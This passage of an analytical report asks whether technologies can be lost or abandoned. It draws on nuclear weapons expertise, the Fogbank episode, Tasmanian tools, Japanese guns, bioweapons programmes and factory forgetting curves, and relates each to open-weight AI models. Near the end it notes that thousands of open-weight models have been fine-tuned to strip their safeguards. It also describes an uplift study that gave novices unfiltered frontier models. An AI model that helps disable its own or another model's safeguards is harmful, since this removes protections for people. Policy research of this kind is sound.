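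The most important qualification is that a group might find a much shorter route to a crude weapon if it could get hold of fissile material, wanted only one device and didn't much care how well it worked. Every well-documented programme had aimed at a reliable arsenal and had spent accordingly. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could succeed, and other experts denied it. In a later analysis that he signed, Taylor still thought it possible but put more emphasis on the expertise the group would need. Nobody is known to have tried. In a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out someone making a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

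The argument therefore works best for a dependable arsenal, which matters most to governments and least to terrorists. For a single crude weapon, the main barrier is control over fissile material, which would have to continue however much weapon designers forgot.

### Knowledge after the end of testing

MacKenzie and Spinardi also raised the possibility that nuclear weapons could be uninvented by accident. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing by 1995, and no new designs were expected. As people with testing experience retired, their successors would have to look after ageing weapons using only computer models. Senior figures at Los Alamos shared this worry. When 22 of them met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future, one said the frightening part was that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons nobody had tested.

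Computer specialists, engineers and production workers each held part of the knowledge that this worry assumes only a few dozen designers had. The end of testing could change the form of that knowledge without destroying it.

US spending supports this. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a meeting where one of the laboratory directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The resulting programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion. It paid for some of the most powerful experimental machines in the world, which gave the laboratories several other ways to check their judgment once testing ended.

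It's hard to tell whether the new knowledge is as good as the old, because the obvious check would be a nuclear test. But the retirement of one group of experts doesn't necessarily mean that an institution has forgotten what they knew. If it keeps its budget and continues to recruit, it can replace a skill with a different one that does the same job.

If testing ends but the laboratories and plants stay open and keep recruiting, younger people can still learn the work. Closing the whole complex would end that. MacKenzie and Spinardi's figure of two generations is a guess, but the length of a working life makes it plausible. Someone who finished training at 30 on the day the laboratories closed would be 70 forty years later, and nobody younger would ever have done the work.

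### Fogbank

In one well-documented case, the United States closed a plant and later needed its product. The product was Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed more Fogbank.

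Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and that almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA considered developing an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that, having made Fogbank before, it could do so again. NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that such assumptions are often wrong.

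The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the finished batches and launched an emergency effort, which failed to keep the work on schedule. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008.

Engineers at Los Alamos published their own account in 2009, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. The new team had rebuilt the process from historical records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warhead depended on an impurity that the old process had left in, and the team had not known they needed to reproduce it. They had to change the new process to put the impurity back.

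GAO put the cost of the failure at $69 million, and commentators often treat that figure as the price of forgetting. Only $22 million went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million kept an assembly plant and its technicians ready during the wait. The total was a little over 2% of what the agency then expected the W76 programme to cost. Because it is an overrun, it excludes what the agency had originally planned to spend on the new plant.

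In answers to the public that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe, although retirements had made it harder to start again from scratch. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Los Alamos engineers evidently disagreed, since they called their article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The two accounts can be reconciled, because the agency had a recipe but following it did not at first produce usable Fogbank.

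People on several sides had reasons to describe the episode as they did. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that supporters of a new generation of warheads had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours arms control, blamed bad management and denied that the audit showed a lack of expertise. Its explanation has some merit. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and the agency had also cut short its work at the pilot plant when it moved the money elsewhere. But good management would have helped mainly by giving the agency more time to relearn the process, and it would not have needed that time if it still knew how to make Fogbank.

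Fogbank suggests that a closed production line can lose essential skill in about ten years, much sooner than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested for nuclear weapons as a whole. It also shows that such a loss can be reversed when the rest of the weapons programme survives. The agency still had laboratories, money, some records and a customer who insisted on the original material, and it was making Fogbank successfully about a year after discovering the faulty batches. By 2007, better computer models also gave it more confidence in a substitute than it could have had in 2000, so a newer skill could partly make up for the lost one. A country that had closed all of its laboratories would have none of these advantages.

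### Disarmament as a matter of degree

No large nuclear power has ever closed its whole weapons complex, so nobody knows how long the knowledge would survive a closure. South Africa is the closest case. It began work in 1971, could build a weapon by 1979, and had given up the programme before publicly admitting to it in 1993. The programme was small and covert, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think it partly took the kind of short cuts that worry them. They also report that American intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

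South Africa shows that a government can dismantle a nuclear weapons programme, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge then disappears. The programme was young, and foreign cooperation on nuclear power had helped to train the country's engineers, whose skills did not depend on the country having bombs. South Africa has not rearmed, perhaps because it can't do so easily, or perhaps only because it has not wanted to.

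Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, calls these two explanations capacity and intent. Capacity is the materials, expertise and facilities a state would need to rearm, and intent is its political wish to do so. Ritchie treats irreversibility as a scale that depends on how hard and costly rearmament would be. At the low end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and everything else. Further along, it gives up the means of producing warheads. Further still, it accepts limits on civil nuclear power, because a state with reactors and a fuel industry can rearm more easily than one without. The scale extends to conventional arms and even the social prestige of military power, though Ritchie grants that demands of that size might prevent disarmament from starting.

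Nothing on the scale is a guarantee. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state would probably manage to rebuild nuclear weapons if it made this a national priority regardless of time, difficulty and cost. Because no process could deliver "total" irreversibility, he prefers the goal of "adequate" irreversibility. That seems right, but the fact that nobody can make disarmament perfectly irreversible doesn't mean the capability is perfectly permanent.

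Ritchie also argues that a nuclear weapons complex lasts only if governments keep funding it, modernising its plants, training recruits and persuading each new set of politicians that it is worth having. When they stop, it starts to deteriorate, and the longer they stop, the harder it is to rebuild. His evidence comes mainly from the United States after the Cold War, and he calls the analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed.

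On this evidence, a nuclear capability fades only if someone closes the institutions that practise it and keeps them closed for decades. Even then, a determined state could probably reinvent it, though closure would delay it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. If rearmament took years of visible effort, other countries would have a chance to detect it and respond before it succeeded. The delay exists because a weapon must still be built from its blueprint, whereas a file of model weights is already the trained model and needs only a machine to run it.

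## Other technologies that were lost, given up or kept

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case for studying how technologies disappear, because only a few states have ever made them and those states kept their methods secret. Many more people have made bone tools, canoes and guns, yet some communities stopped making them. The circumstances in which they stopped suggest what would have to happen for an AI capability to disappear.

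### Tasmania's shrinking toolkit

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and cut them off. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the islanders had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

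Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians lost technologies they once had. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones are common in older remains but disappear across the island by 3,800 years ago. Neither bone tools nor fishing had returned by the time Europeans arrived, although stone tools had improved slightly in the meantime.

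Henrich attributes the loss to isolation, which left too few people learning from one another. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation copies the best learner. The larger the group, the more likely it is that its best learner is good enough to make up for what most people lose in copying.

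Under Henrich's assumption about how copying errors are distributed, the best of N people exceeds the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner falls short of the person they copied by α − 0.577β. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is smaller. The table applies this to two hypothetical skills, with β set at 1. The smaller group of 800 is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, which had about 4,000 people at European contact. He reaches 800 by excluding children and older people and allowing for men and women learning different skills.

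| Skill | α | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy | 5 | 83 | +4.1 | +2.3 |
| Harder to copy | 8 | about 1,670 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

The same fall in population can leave an easy skill improving while a hard one decays, which would fit a record in which stone tools improved and bone tools vanished. The decay stops once people switch to tools that the smaller group can sustain. Under this model, a lost skill might also stay lost. A gifted person may reinvent it, but if each generation copies it less well, it will disappear again, perhaps leaving no trace for archaeologists.

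Some archaeologists think Tasmania's climate made the missing tools unnecessary. Henrich replies that the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the colder southern tip of South America, used bows, nets and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their tools for getting food were as simple as the Tasmanians'. Since the Tiwi outnumbered the Tasmanians, this comparison is better evidence for the effect of isolation than for the effect of population size.

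### The case against the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the evidence and the assumptions. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If the population had become too small to sustain difficult skills, those should have been lost first. The evidence for fishing is also uncertain, since Henrich reports a suggestion that the fish bones came from the guts of seals that people had butchered.

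Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies learn by copying the best practitioner. Many studies suggest they learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copies only a parent, the link between population size and skill disappears. A shrinking community could practise more, trade, or accept a smaller catch from its nets. Eight studies tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two of them found that larger populations had more complex technology.

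Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They pointed out that the original model allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to sustain it stays the same. They cited evidence that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. They also objected that many of the unfavourable studies counted everyone in a population, when the theory concerns how many people share information. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

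Experiments have not settled whether larger groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants, and flight distances improved over successive generations only when each participant learned from one. The researchers suspected that the extra examples overloaded people's memories.

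The model describes a way that skills could decay, but Tasmania is weak evidence that they did decay that way. Whoever is right about Tasmania, the model implies that if copying is perfect, α and β are both zero and nothing is lost between generations, however small N is. An exact copy of an AI model file therefore doesn't degrade when few people have it. The skill of running the AI model, which people partly learn from one another, can still decay.

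Canoe-making in the Pacific is another possible case of loss, followed in one place by partial recovery. Henrich describes reports by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who published an essay in 1912 on "useful arts" that had disappeared. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were no use for fishing, even though they had not run out of materials. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people stopped making canoes altogether for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island were gradually relearning the craft, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not reach other island groups. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular explanation.

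### Guns in Japan

Japan is the best-known example of a country that is supposed to have given up a technology by choice. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had beaten swords in Japan by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's, but after 1637 Japan turned away from guns for over 200 years. Perrin took this as proof that a society can give up a military technology, an idea with obvious appeal to people who hoped for nuclear disarmament.

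Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account because the archives contradict it. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants' weapons confiscated in 1588, but mainly to stop them from carrying swords, which marked the warrior class. Peasants kept many of their guns under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.

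Most of these guns were for hunting or protecting crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, describes them as farm implements that villagers used against animals but not against one another. Enomoto explains that lords and peasants informally agreed not to fire on each other, even during uprisings. The government threatened to severely punish villages that used weapons in disputes over land or water, and villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. According to Howell, growing fear of bandits and masterless samurai led people to treat the guns as weapons again from the 1840s.

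Perrin was closer to the truth about manufacturing. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai, a major centre of production, fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation, and that peace alone doesn't explain the decline. "Ended" is too strong, because gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, by the Japanese transport ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai also secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up a gun works that lasted until the nineteenth century.

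When the shogunate collapsed in the 1860s, Japan had its first large-scale war in two centuries. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) describes how armies reorganised and adopted new technology. Two centuries of restrictions had probably left Japan with older weapons than it would otherwise have had, but it could still make and use guns.

Japan gave up a large share of its guns under foreign occupation after 1945. Enomoto reports that by March 1946 the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles. Each prefecture seems to have had five or six rounds of collection, some with house searches, and frightened owners buried weapons. The strict law that followed is still largely in place. So a government with enough control over its population can remove a widespread technology from most private hands, though a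 hidden model file, unlike a buried rifle, can be used to make new copies.

### Biological weapons programmes

Written instructions may not be enough to protect a technology from the kind of loss that the Pacific islanders suffered. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation, studied how far such instructions helped state and terrorist programmes, drawing partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that scientific publications and materials do not by themselves give a group the ability to make a weapon, because much depends on how the group organises its people. Teams need to stay together, share their failures as well as their results, and have managers who understand the work.

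Secrecy makes this harder. A programme that divides its staff into separate compartments is less likely to be discovered, but people in one compartment may never learn that colleagues in another have already solved their problem. The Soviet programme had the money and staff to carry on for decades despite such failures to share knowledge, but Iraq's much smaller programme was less able to withstand them.

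Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money and some scientifically trained members in the early 1990s, but it was secretive and its leader interfered with the work. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone. It later killed people with a chemical weapon, so poor organisation does not always stop a dangerous group from doing harm.

These cases leave some doubt about how much organisation mattered. Former weapons scientists may overstate the importance of their own experience, and some programmes faced outside pressure or had little time. A programme that succeeded and stayed secret would also be missing from the sample. Still, several groups struggled to use knowledge that others already had, much as states with nuclear designs did. Researchers have begun to test whether an AI model could make up for missing colleagues by studying people new to laboratory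 work.

### Do technologies ever disappear worldwide?

All of these losses were local. When Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, people across the strait in mainland Australia kept making them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technologies almost never disappear from the whole world. He took a page of farm tools from an 1890s mail-order catalogue and found that someone still made every item on it. The radio journalist Robert Krulwich doubted the general claim and in 2011 invited the public to find counterexamples. Kelly could often reply that someone, perhaps a hobbyist, still made what they suggested.

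Whether Kelly is right depends partly on what counts as one technology. Warhead materials in general have not disappeared, but one of them, Fogbank, went out of production for years. Similarly, language models could last indefinitely even if nearly every model released in 2026 became unusable. Kelly's standard is also easy to meet, because a few hobbyists making flint arrowheads are enough to keep that technology alive even though flint is no longer important to warfare.

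Kelly's catalogue also has a sampling problem, because it lists tools that were already selling well enough for a large company to advertise them. If six people in one valley knew a technique and died without teaching it, nobody today would know to look for it. The number of forgotten technologies is unknown, so Kelly's test can't show that loss is rare in general. It is better evidence about widely sold, well-documented products, and a popular open-weight model is more like those than like a local craft.

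In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that histories of technology concentrate on when people invented things, and so miss how long people go on using them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with hundreds of thousands of horses, decades after the invention of the lorry. Edgerton also stresses that technologies can disappear and later return. People may likewise keep using an old AI model after a better one appears, if the old one is cheaper or already built into their work. That would weaken the assumption that a release stops mattering as soon as a substitute exists.

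The cases of loss need the same caution, because people may stop using a technology they no longer want, and archaeologists often can't distinguish this from forgetting. Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it, so they may have stopped fishing because their tastes changed. A better test is what happens when people want the technology again. Japan's armies rearmed quickly in the 1860s, which suggests that they had never lost the ability. The Banks Islanders relearned canoe-building slowly and built worse canoes than before, which looks much more like loss. No comparable test exists for Tasmanian bone tools.

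### When skills disappear

Four conditions recur in the cases where a skill was more likely to have been lost: few people had it, little of it was written down, nobody was using it, and the community was cut off from others who could teach it. No one has counted the communities that met these conditions and lost nothing, so the cases can't show how likely a community in that position is to lose a skill.

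Simulations give some support to three of the conditions, though their results depend on their assumptions:

- **Few holders.** *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) models a society divided into specialist guilds that share no tools. Each guild behaves like a small separate population, so specialisation may produce more complex tools but also make them easier to lose.
- **No continuing use.** *Use it or lose it* (2025) models whether Neanderthals could have kept up a practice of lighting campfires from wildfires. They lost it more often than they kept it, because memory of the skill faded without ways to refresh it.
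- **Isolation.** *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) finds that groups could avoid losing useful practices even in hard times, provided they adopted practices from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own.

The table compares three cases with a model that many people have downloaded.

| Technology | Few holders? | Little written down? | Out of use? | Isolated? | Did it return? |
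|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks Islands canoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fogbank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through secrecy | Yes |
| Japanese guns | No | No | No | Largely | Never lost |
| Widely downloaded model | No | Partly | Not at first | No | — |

Isolation alone did not make Tokugawa Japan lose guns. The country restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, but it had many gun owners, written manuals and a daily use for guns on farms.

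A widely downloaded model has many holders, and its users can exchange files and advice across the world. The written record is partial, because developers often publish the weights without everything needed to rebuild the model.

Continuing use is the protection most likely to fail. Once people move to newer models, they have little reason to maintain the software that ran the old one or to teach anyone how it works. Fewer people may also know how to keep a model running than the number of downloads suggests. If a million people have a model but all depend on one program that five volunteers maintain, those five have most of the necessary skill.

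## Statistical studies of how fast organisations forget

Case histories show that skills can disappear, but rarely how quickly. Factories provide better data, because many recorded the hours of work that went into each ship or plane. Economists have used these records to estimate how much of its experience an organisation loses each month. For the same group of wartime shipyards, their estimates range from zero to about a quarter.

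### Learning curves and forgetting curves

In 1936 T. P. Wright published evidence that planes took less labour to build as a manufacturer built more of them. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains that Wright's estimates led engineers to expect labour per plane to fall by 20% every time total past output doubled. The learning curve that describes this is

L = A·E^(−b)

where L is the hours of labour needed for the next unit, E is the organisation's experience, A is the number of hours when E equals 1, and b is how strongly experience reduces labour. In Wright's version, E is simply the number of units made so far. A value of 0.32 for b gives the 20% fall, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. If the tenth plane takes 100,000 hours, the twentieth takes 80,000 and the fortieth takes 64,000.

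In this version, a plane from ten years ago adds as much to experience as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in 1990. They kept the first equation but let experience fade:

Eₜ = δ·Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here t is the month, Eₜ is experience at the start of that month, and qₜ₋₁ is the number of units made in the month before. The retention rate, δ, is the share of experience the organisation keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the equation reduces to Wright's. If δ is 0.95, the organisation loses 5% of its experience every month and has to replace it by making more units.

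A factory can therefore lose skill without ever stopping work. At a steady output of q planes a month, experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), where the monthly loss equals the monthly output. With a δ of 0.96, a factory that makes two planes a month levels off at 2/0.04, or 50 planes' worth of experience, even if it has built 500. If output drops to one plane every two months, experience gradually falls towards 12.5. With a b of 0.63, Benkard's estimate for one airliner, each plane would eventually take about 2.4 times as much labour as before.

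"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this, because an organisation can lose skill without anyone forgetting anything if experienced people leave and newcomers replace them.

### The Liberty ships

Liberty ships were standard cargo ships that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reports that 16 yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years. Labour productivity rose by about 40% a year, and the time to build a ship fell from over six months to thirty days.

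Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their forgetting equation to wartime ship production and found that experience faded very fast. The physicist César Hidalgo, in a 2025 book quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep about 3% to 14% of its experience after a year.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-examined the case using data from primary sources in the US National Archives. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month. At 5% a month, a yard would keep about 54% of its experience after a year.

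Thompson used the archival data to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a less familiar ship will need more hours per ship even if it has lost no experience. If the equation has no term for the switch, those extra hours look like lost experience. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve and looked at labour turnover, so the product mix may not explain the whole difference from the 1990 estimates. Still, Thompson's estimates deserve more weight because they come from richer data on the same case.

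### The Lockheed L-1011

Unlike the wartime shipyards, Lockheed had no customer who would buy every L-1011 it could build, and the airliner competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984, and yearly output varied between 4 and 42 planes. Benkard obtained Lockheed's labour records, which had complete figures for 238 of the planes.

At first the L-1011 followed a classic learning curve. By the 112th plane, in the fifth year of production, labour per plane had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane had taken. Then it rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

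An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but the full series badly. When Benkard let experience fade over time, the unexplained variation fell by about three-quarters. The estimated share of experience retained from one month to the next, δ, was 0.952. It rose to 0.960, equivalent to retaining 61% over a year, when Benkard accounted for a version with a shorter fuselage that Lockheed began making in 1978. Only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, so the first of the new planes took roughly 25% more labour than one of the old type would have.

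Benkard attributes the forgetting mostly to staff changes. Aircraft makers lay people off when orders fall, and often can't get the same people back when orders recover. Lockheed's union contract made this worse by giving senior workers rights over other jobs when the workforce grew or shrank. One job opening could move as many as ten people into new positions, and the company had to retrain them.

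Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that the three added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the equation. Owners of grounded aircraft sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. These additions explained the MD-80's rising costs without any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011 they had no data from Lockheed on parts shortages, so they used a proxy, but they still found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had.

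They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. That is weak evidence against Benkard, because strikers usually return to their old jobs, while laid-off workers often don't. Supervisors also took over work on the line during strikes, which would have kept some of the knowledge fresh. Benkard had already tested whether a three-month strike in 1977 explained the rise in labour and concluded that it didn't.

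The parts shortages are a more serious problem for Benkard's estimate. Hours per plane peaked while output was recovering, not while it was low. A company training many new people would show this pattern, but so would one whose suppliers couldn't keep up. The two are hard to tell apart using records from a single production line, so Benkard's estimate of 4% a month is probably too high, though it is hard to judge by how much from a proxy for shortages.

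### Why the estimates differ

The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column is for an organisation that makes nothing for a year, and assumes the traditional 20% learning curve.

| Experience lost each month | Where the figure comes from | Left after a year | Time to lose half | Hours per unit after a year (100 = before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote and colleagues, high end | 3% | 2.4 months | 302 |
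| 15% | Argote and colleagues, low end | 14% | 4.3 months | 187 |
| 6% | Thompson, high end (per Hidalgo) | 48% | 11 months | 127 |
| 5% | Within the same range | 54% | 14 months | 122 |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 17 months | 117 |
| 3% | Thompson, low end (per Hidalgo) | 69% | 23 months | 112 |
| 0% | Thompson, if there was no forgetting | 100% | Never | 100 |

Part of the disagreement is statistical. When output is smooth, fast learning with some forgetting looks almost the same as slower learning with none. In Benkard's example, the same data would fit either a 20% learning rate or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Researchers can distinguish the two only when output swings widely, which is also when companies hire new workers, run short of parts and introduce new product models.

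In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through a year of assembly at one plant and counted defects instead of labour hours. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks. When they added forgetting to their equation, they estimated that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience every week, or roughly 14% to 28% a month, which is about the same as the early figures for the Liberty ships. But the equation fitted the data almost as well without forgetting, so a high estimated rate of loss can be weak evidence that any loss occurred.

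The car plant also suggests where an organisation's experience is held. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, with new workers whose training was a week of watching the first shift. Almost from the beginning, they made fewer defects than the first shift. Levitt and colleagues infer that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organisation, and they found that absenteeism had only a small effect on quality. If the workers on the line hold little of the knowledge, their leaving should matter less.

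Real differences between industries probably explain some of the spread too. Benkard could name only aircraft, ships and service franchises as businesses where researchers had documented forgetting by then. All three depend heavily on labour, have fairly high staff turnover, and seem to learn mainly through individual workers. Brachet and David (2011) later added ambulance companies to the list in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*. They separated the effect of staff leaving from that of individual skills fading, and found that the fading was sizable. The type of task may matter as well. According to the psychological research reviewed in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, people forget little of a continuous skill such as riding a bicycle but may forget a good deal of a procedure such as operating a computer.

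At the other extreme, *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) found no sign of forgetting in ten years of weekly data from a leading maker of high-technology components. Epple and Argote both worked on this study and had helped to produce the very high 1990 estimates for the shipyards.

### Efficiency is not the same as ability

These studies measure how efficiently an organisation makes something, not whether it can make it at all. Even with forgetting at 25% a month, a shipyard that lost 97% of its experience would need only about three times as many hours per ship. That might ruin a company, but a government that badly wanted ships could still get them.

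The equations also can't be used to estimate how long the ability itself would take to disappear. If production stops for good, E shrinks towards zero and the predicted hours grow without limit. That can't be right, since Lockheed built its first L-1011 with no experience of building L-1011s. Lockheed never made fewer than four planes in a year, and the formula describes factories that slow down and speed up again, not a plant that closes for a decade. When the United States tried to make Fogbank again, labour hours were a minor issue because the early batches didn't work.

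A figure such as 4% a month is therefore no basis for predicting when a country would have to reinvent nuclear weapons or anything else. It does suggest that the cost of restarting can begin to rise within months of a slowdown, long before the people who know the work retire.

### AI developers and chipmakers

None of these studies covers a team that trains AI models. If such a team learned and forgot at the rates Benkard estimated for Lockheed, it would need about 36% more labour to repeat its last project after a year's break. If it lost 25% of its experience a month, with the same learning exponent b, it would need almost nine times the original labour, so the range is too wide to be much use for planning.

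AI developers would forget quickly, as Lockheed did, if their skill rests with individuals who can leave, and the tacit knowledge of model builders may well be of this kind. If most of what they have learned is in their code and tools, which a newcomer can run on the first day, they would forget slowly, like the car plant. A team can also partly control how fast it forgets. Benkard suggests that a company might keep underused workers on, or arrange to rehire them, to protect its experience.

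The evidence suggests that chip makers forget more slowly, at least while a plant is running. Benkard notes that learning in semiconductors comes mainly from engineers fine-tuning the process, whereas in aircraft it comes from workers repeating their tasks. Egelman and colleagues studied the closest comparison, a component maker, and found no measurable forgetting.

But a chipmaker's experience can also lose value when new chips replace old ones. Egelman and colleagues cite research by Irwin and Klenow on seven generations of memory chips. Experience with earlier chips carried over to a statistically significant degree in five of the generations, but the effect was large enough to matter economically in only two. A company that stopped making chips for several years might therefore suffer less from forgetting how to make the old ones than from never having learned to make the new ones. The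 same could be true of AI developers, whose methods also change quickly.

None of these estimates cover stored model weights, because a learning curve describes the cost of making the next unit, not the condition of units already made. A shipyard's forgetting did not affect the Liberty ships already at sea. Running a stored model takes a separate skill, which none of these studies measured.

Forgetting among developers could even make an old release matter for longer, because substitutes for the released model would arrive more slowly if the teams that train new models broke up and lost their skills. In Commey's model, if the substitution rate falls from 0.95 to 0.45 a year, the share of a release's effect that remains after five years rises from about 1% to about 10%.

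## Experiments on whether AI models replace hands-on skill

A design for a warhead, a canoe or an airliner is of limited use to people who lack the skill to build one. Model weights are a finished product, so only people who want to train a new model need the skill used to train the existing one.

Users of a released model still need some skill, but how much depends on what they want to do. Running a model takes mostly explicit knowledge, because people can copy the software that runs it as well as the model itself. A newer model could probably help someone repair an old model's software. Adapting a model takes more skill, but many people have it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

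Training a model as good as the original is much harder. Turning a model's answers into results in the physical world can also be hard, since someone has to grow the cells or weld the pipe. Researchers have tested how hard this is most carefully in biology, because they worry that AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

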